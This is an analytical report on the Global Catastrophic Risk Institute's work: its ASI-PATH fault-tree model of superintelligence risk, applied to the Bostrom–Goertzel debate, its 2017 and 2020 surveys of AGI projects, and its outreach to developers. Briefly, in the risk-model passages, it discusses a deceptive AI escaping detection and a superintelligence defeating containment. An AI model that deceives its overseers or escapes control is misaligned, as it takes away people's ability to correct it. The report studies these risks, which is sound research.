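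These caveats weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Baum and colleagues remark that even a 10% risk could justify extensive government regulation, so the two men would seem to agree that ASI is a major risk. But the 10% figure is Baum and colleagues' own, and it assumes that a seed AI is certain. Goertzel conceded that a superintelligence might destroy humanity, but he opposed strict government control of AGI research. He also thought AGI had a good chance of protecting people from other dangerous technologies, a benefit that a fault tree for AI catastrophe leaves out.

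The paper argues that the details of its analysis are more valuable than the totals, because breaking the risk into parts shows where two experts disagree and which decisions depend on who is right. This argument is largely convincing. The model separates Bostrom's and Goertzel's views on deception from their views on teaching values, so a reader can side with Goertzel on one and Bostrom on the other. Without it, readers of Bostrom's book and Goertzel's review could easily conclude only that one man is a pessimist and the other an optimist.

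But a model can only locate disagreements that fit its structure. Goertzel's deepest objection is that advanced minds may not be goal-driven in the way Bostrom assumes. ASI-PATH cannot represent this objection, because half of its conditions are about whether the AI's goals and the actions that follow from them are safe. Illustrative inputs also cannot support a decision that depends on the size of the risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still hard to use directly for ranking safety measures or setting risk thresholds.

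### The rest of the collaboration

The Future of Life Institute's $100,000 grant paid for both ASI-PATH and the 2017 paper. Yampolskiy was on the project team but probably did not lead it, since Baum (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, calls himself co-principal investigator and names only Barrett alongside him. According to Kumar, however, the project's two publications by September 2016 were both Yampolskiy's: a classification of the ways AI could become dangerous, and a paper with Federico Pistono on malevolent AI. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy also had a roughly 100-page document that they planned to turn into the first book on superintelligence risk analysis. No such book appears in GCRI's list of publications, which runs to 2024.

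Their other joint grant was for work on cybersecurity rather than ASI. The US Department of Homeland Security gave GCRI $50,000 in 2015–2016 to study failures of authentication, the checks that computer systems use to confirm who someone is. Barrett, Baum and Yampolskiy shared the work, which suited Yampolskiy's background in cybersecurity. The department had already been funding Barrett and Baum's research on emerging technologies with Jun Zhuang since 2013.

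Yampolskiy also helped GCRI publish its work. He was one of four editors of *The Technological Singularity* (2017), which contains a chapter by Barrett and Baum on managing the risks of ASI research. Baum's CV marks the chapter as not peer reviewed. In the same year, GCRI announced that Yampolskiy and three others would edit a special issue of the journal *Informatica* on superintelligence. The paper on Bostrom and Goertzel came out in *Informatica* that December, very probably in that issue. Its acknowledgements thank the other three guest editors, Ryan Carey, Matthijs Maas and Nell Watson, for comments on a draft. Baum's CV does not mark this paper as unreviewed, but because one of the editors co-wrote it and the others commented on it, it had an easier route to publication than most papers.

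The last joint publication on GCRI's list is *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, which appeared in *Foresight* in 2019 and won the journal's award for an outstanding paper in 2020. It has 14 authors, including Sotala and Maas, so it is weaker evidence than the three-author paper of 2017 that Baum and Yampolskiy worked closely together.

### Yampolskiy and Goertzel since then

Yampolskiy argued in his 2024 book that superintelligence may be uncontrollable. His views now differ from Goertzel's more than Bostrom's do in the model. Goertzel wrote in 2015 that pursuing AGI was more likely to do good than harm, and his continued work in the field suggests he still thinks so.

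ASI-PATH gives a rough idea of the distance. If nobody can control a superintelligence, then containment and human attempts to make its goals safe are bound to fail, so P3 and P4 are both 1. Under the paper's other assumptions, the risk then equals P5, which is 50% using Goertzel's figure and 95% using Bostrom's. Goertzel's own positions gave a risk of 10%. In 2017 Yampolskiy co-wrote a paper that gave Goertzel's view a weight of 90% on whether people would catch a deceptive AI in time, and 70% on whether they could teach it good values. Either he has become much more pessimistic since then, or those weights were closer to his co-authors' views than to his own.

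## GCRI's surveys of AGI projects and its outreach to developers

In their 2017 risk model, Baum and his co-authors assumed that somebody would build a self-improving AI. A month before that paper came out, Baum (2017) published *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which found 45 active AGI research and development projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched more widely for their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72.

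Other researchers had already surveyed AGI projects, but mostly to compare technical designs. GCRI wanted facts relevant to policy, such as how many projects there were, which countries they were in and whether they worked on safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a game-theory model in which the danger grows with the number of competitors, because each can gain by skimping on safety to finish first.

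### How GCRI found the projects

Much of the search covered the AGI community's own publications. For the 2020 survey, the authors searched the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and the AGI conference proceedings from 2018 to 2020, since the 2017 survey had covered the earlier volumes. They also checked older technical surveys, including two by Goertzel, and ran keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar and LinkedIn. In 2020 they added Crunchbase (a company database), GitHub (a code-sharing site) and suggestions from readers of the first survey.

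They also borrowed Goertzel's definition of AGI as the ability to handle varied goals and tasks in varied settings. He calls the AGI community a "fuzzy set", and the GCRI authors agreed, so they had to use judgement about which projects belonged. They included projects that described their aim as AGI and those working towards something that others would call AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. They put another 39, which advertised an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it, on a separate list.

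A project counted as active if it had published any visible update in the previous three years. This test is loose enough that the 72 projects counted as active in 2020 include Uber AI Labs, which Uber had just shut down, according to its entry.

The AGI community's help accounts for little of the survey's growth. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. The authors found the other 13 with their 2017 methods, which included web searches and their own knowledge as well as the journal and the proceedings. So at most 14 of the 39 came from the community's publications and readers' suggestions. Three readers had suggested projects: Colin Hales, and Marek Rosa and Olga Afanasjeva of GoodAI, an AGI company in Prague.

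However, the authors rated 37 of the 39 newly found projects as small or small-medium and none as large. They had already found all the largest projects with their 2017 methods.

### Turning web pages into ratings

The authors read what each project had published about itself, along with press coverage and research papers, and sorted the information into fixed categories, a method social scientists call coding. The table gives the seven attributes and the results for 2020. Four projects count under two types of institution, and some stated more than one goal.

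| Attribute | What the authors looked for | Results for the 72 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Where the project has its home | 39 private companies, 15 academic, 6 public companies, 6 nonprofits, 3 government, 7 none |
| Open-source code | Whether outsiders can get the AGI code | 33 online, 5 on request, 34 neither |
| Military connections | Any military funding or collaboration, even on other work | 9 yes, 2 no, 61 unspecified |
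| Country | Where the leadership is, plus partner countries | 32 led from the US, 5 from China, 4 from the UK, the rest elsewhere or unknown |
| Stated goals | Explicit statements by the project or its team | 38 to benefit humanity, 26 to advance knowledge, 3 to make a profit, 18 unspecified; a few others |
| Engagement on safety | Work on AGI safety, or opinions about it | 18 active, 12 moderate, 4 dismissive, 38 unspecified |
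| Size | Mainly full-time staff, from about five or fewer to 50 or more | 30 small, 23 small-medium, 13 medium, 2 medium-large, 4 large |

GCRI's surveys record each project's institution, whether its code is open-source and whether it has military connections. These attributes match a question in the AGI-09 assessment about whether a company, an open-source project or the US military would be the most dangerous builder of AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite that assessment as one reason for recording institutions, and note that its respondents disagreed most about open-source and military projects.

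Goertzel and Bostrom were still arguing about open source in 2017. Goertzel wanted AGI developers to share their code because he distrusted large corporations, which he thought would concentrate wealth and influence government policy in their favour. Bostrom warned that giving everyone the same code would make the race to build AGI closer. About half the projects in GCRI's surveys shared code, so the question was a practical one, though the surveys don't show who was right.

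Military involvement looked less urgent. Most of the nine projects with military connections did basic research with military funding or co-authors. The main exceptions were Cyc, which had worked on terrorism analysis for US defence agencies, and SoarTech, a company that grew out of the academic project Soar and advertises military applications. GCRI found no military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though a secret programme would not show up in public sources.

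### What changed between the surveys

Baum identified 45 projects in 30 countries, and the later survey listed 72 in 37. Most of the increase came from better searching, since 24 of the 39 new entries had already been active in 2017. Adding these and one more project that had since stopped, Fitzgerald and colleagues put the 2017 total at 70 or more projects in 36 countries. They counted 15 projects that started and 13 that stopped between the two surveys.

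Engagement on safety also barely changed. Of the 70 projects in 2017, 16 were "active", meaning they did dedicated work on AGI safety. Another 11 were "moderate", meaning they acknowledged the issue but did no such work, and 4 were "dismissive", meaning they argued that the concerns were misguided. The other 39 were "unspecified", which meant only that the authors had found too little information to judge.

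They took the large unspecified group as a strong sign that developers were neglecting safety, though they allowed that some might be working on it privately. They are probably right that many were neglecting it, but the group also includes projects that published very little about anything. AGI Brain, for example, a project by a researcher in Iran, has no rating for goals, military connections or safety.

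The survey describes two main clusters, one of companies that wanted to benefit humanity and took safety seriously, and the other of academics who wanted to advance knowledge and paid safety little attention. Of the 45 projects at companies, 26 stated humanitarian goals, while 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectual ones. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) had already described an "intellectualist" faction that develops AI for intellectual reasons.

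The difference on safety is much smaller. Among projects based only at companies, 19 of 42 (45%) were active or moderate, compared with 5 of 13 (38%) among the purely academic ones. Patrick Hammer, a research assistant in Pei Wang's team at Temple University, created one of the academic projects, ANSNA. The authors left its safety rating unspecified, though they noted that Hammer may share Wang's views on the ethics of AGI. Rating it moderate would have raised the academic share to 46%, closing the gap. The corporate share is low partly because the 2020 search found many small companies that had published nothing on safety. The authors treated these companies as a third cluster.

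### How OpenCog got its safety rating

OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project, is one of the 18 projects rated active on safety. The evidence in its entry is a statement on the project's own wiki that an AGI should be able to behave far more ethically than any human, and that detailed work on OpenCog's goal system had "done nothing to degrade this belief".

That mostly expresses confidence. Designing a goal system is relevant to safety, but the entry describes no tests of the design and no safeguards, so a moderate rating would have been at least as easy to defend.

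The active category covers a wide range of projects. OpenAI includes safe AGI in its stated mission and did research on long-term safety with DeepMind. Susaro, a small company led by Richard Loosemore, also counts as active because it promised systems almost incapable of turning unfriendly. Loosemore has called AGI doomsday scenarios logically incoherent. Under the coding rules, a project that is both active and dismissive counts as active, so the 18 active projects include some whose developers think the problem is easy.

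Goertzel's other project, SingularityNET, uses OpenCog technology and aims eventually to produce AGI, but the survey leaves its engagement on safety unspecified, so the coders did not simply transfer an opinion of Goertzel from one project to the other. Their judgement did matter in assigning SingularityNET's home country. The 2017 survey listed China, but the same information would have given no home country under the 2020 rules, and newer information pointed to the Netherlands.

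Goertzel, Rosa and Afanasjeva, all from surveyed projects, commented on drafts of the 2020 survey. They could correct mistakes an outsider would miss, but they had an interest in how their projects came across. There is no sign that Goertzel received favourable treatment. OpenCog's safety rating was unchanged from 2017, its size rating fell, and SingularityNET got no credit for safety. Still, the authors don't report which comments they accepted.

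Their best protection against bias is the evidence they published. Each entry in the appendices gives the ratings and links to sources, often with a quotation, so readers can look up OpenCog's statement and disagree with the rating, as the authors invite them to do. They report no test in which two people coded the same projects independently, which would have shown how often the ratings depend on the coder.

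### What the surveys missed

GCRI searched mainly in English, so it probably missed projects in China, Russia and elsewhere. Six projects active in 2017 also had no public presence until later, and GCRI guessed that a similar number were hidden in 2020.

They did not interview developers systematically, although they recommended this for future work. Public statements are an especially poor guide to motives. Only three projects said that they wanted to make a profit, although 45 were at companies. Researchers who ask AI developers directly can learn things that official statements leave out. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* to find out whether technology companies' priorities and the public debate reflected researchers' own views.

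The most important omission, as of 2026, concerns deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that worked only on deep learning and related techniques unless they had a stated goal of building AGI. There were too many of these projects to check individually, and they would have greatly outnumbered the others. Experts also disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that if it could, the field would look substantially different from the one they described.

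Deep learning has since produced the most general AI systems in existence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers "general-purpose AI", which it defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This definition is close to the definition of AGI that GCRI took from Goertzel.

The 2020 survey included some of the most important developers. OpenAI and DeepMind, which had both said they were trying to build AGI, were two of the four projects rated large. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were attempts to simulate the brain. Google Brain, another Google AI group, appears only in an appendix because the authors judged that it focused on narrow AI. They also looked for AGI projects at seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found none.

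The rule was reasonable for three people checking projects by hand, and the exception for stated aims kept the survey useful. But a deep-learning group's inclusion depended on how it described itself, which is a weak guide to what its technology could become. The figure of 72 is best read as a count of groups that identified with AGI or worked on its older research programmes. GCRI still features the 2020 survey on its AI page and lists no later edition.

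### Why Baum wanted to work with developers' motives

A list of AGI projects reduces risk only if someone can influence the people running them. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) treats influencing developers as a social problem, separate from the technical problem of designing safe AI. Even if researchers invent a safe design, developers still have to choose it.

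Baum divides the ways of persuading developers to build beneficial AI into two kinds. Extrinsic measures come from outside and include laws, institutional rules and financial incentives. They usually rest on the assumption that developers would rather do something else, so someone has to check compliance and punish violations. Intrinsic measures make developers want to build beneficial AI.

He argues that how well outside rules work also depends on how people feel about them. Most dog owners obey laws requiring them to clean up after their dogs, even though the authorities rarely enforce them. But a US constitutional ban on flag burning might lead people to burn more flags in protest. A rule that AI developers saw as ignorant or hostile could backfire in the same way.

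Baum therefore recommends building social norms in favour of beneficial AI, framing the message to appeal to developers, stigmatising harmful AI and using messengers whom developers respect. For AGI researchers, Goertzel would be a more natural messenger than anyone at GCRI. But respected insiders may not believe the message, as Goertzel's dispute with Bostrom suggests.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Baum had little research on AI developers to draw on, so he used examples from other fields, such as environmental protection. Norms among researchers may also have less influence in a company, where executives and investors decide what to build. By 2020, companies hosted more than half of the projects GCRI found.

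### Research review boards

Before he joined GCRI, Yampolskiy had proposed a stricter approach. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2013) argued that AGI research without careful safety design in advance is unethical. They wanted AI research review boards like those that examine medical studies. A team of AI experts with training in ethics would read each research proposal and decide whether it was narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow work could go ahead. AGI work would face restrictions ranging from supervision and funding limits to a partial or complete ban, while safety research would be encouraged.

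This is an extrinsic measure in Baum's terms, but the precedents Yampolskiy and Fox chose support his point about attitudes. They note that university review boards have changed how researchers run experiments despite limited formal power to enforce their decisions. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, which set safety rules for recombinant DNA research that scientists have largely followed, even though breaking them could have brought a competitive advantage. In both cases, compliance depended heavily on researchers' willingness to cooperate.

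Fitzgerald and colleagues took up the proposal as a way to improve safety practices in academic AGI projects. They also saw that its reach was limited, because the number of academic projects was falling and a university board has no authority over a private company. Companies would need other measures, such as government regulation or pressure from their own employees.

The boards would also have to distinguish narrow AI from potential AGI at the proposal stage, and GCRI's own experience shows that this is hard. In 2020, experts disagreed about whether deep learning belonged in the AGI category. A board that sided with the sceptics would have approved the research behind today's general-purpose systems as narrow AI.

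### Contacts with developers

GCRI met developers on 7 June 2018, when Baum and Yampolskiy attended a workshop in San Francisco on coordination between AI developers and between the great powers. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, hosted it. The event notice, which appears with GCRI's *October Newsletter*, lists Yampolskiy as a GCRI Associate, so he still held a post there that summer.

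*Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva et al., 2018) lists 51 participants. Baum and Matthijs Maas represented GCRI. Two people each from GoodAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain also took part, some of them remotely. Afanasjeva, one of the GoodAI participants, commented on GCRI's survey two years later. She also ran a GoodAI competition for ideas on avoiding an AI race, with Yampolskiy as one of the judges.

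The workshop fitted Baum's ideas about norms. Duettmann and colleagues hoped that such meetings would build trust and help organisations converge on common norms. They advised private developers to signal cooperation through public statements and joint research. They also mentioned OpenAI's Charter and Google's AI Principles as recent initiatives by participants' employers, not as results of the meeting.

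Baum also had informal contacts. He thanked Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later headed Anthropic, for conversations that helped with the paper on motivating developers. In 2018 he gave a seminar at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, though that centre works on AI safety and was not trying to build AGI.

GCRI's major outreach effort that year was to the US Congress, on AI and national security, rather than to developers, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 updates*. GCRI had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000. It wrote in its *2018 Annual Report* that it was accomplishing far less than it could because of its small scale.

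These records show that GCRI had contact with developers, but none shows a developer changing a design, a safety practice or a company policy because of GCRI. The 2017 survey has more than 7,000 downloads on the research repository SSRN, but the total doesn't show how many of its readers build AI.

The 2020 survey is a rough check on whether developers' behaviour changed. Fitzgerald and colleagues found only two safety ratings that had changed since 2017 because of something the project itself had done, and they did not credit GCRI with either change. They also raised the rating of Vicarious, a San Francisco company, from moderate to active, citing a long discussion of safety on its website. In it, the company promised to "maintain high standards of industrial safety" and to address many safety issues as it developed its products.
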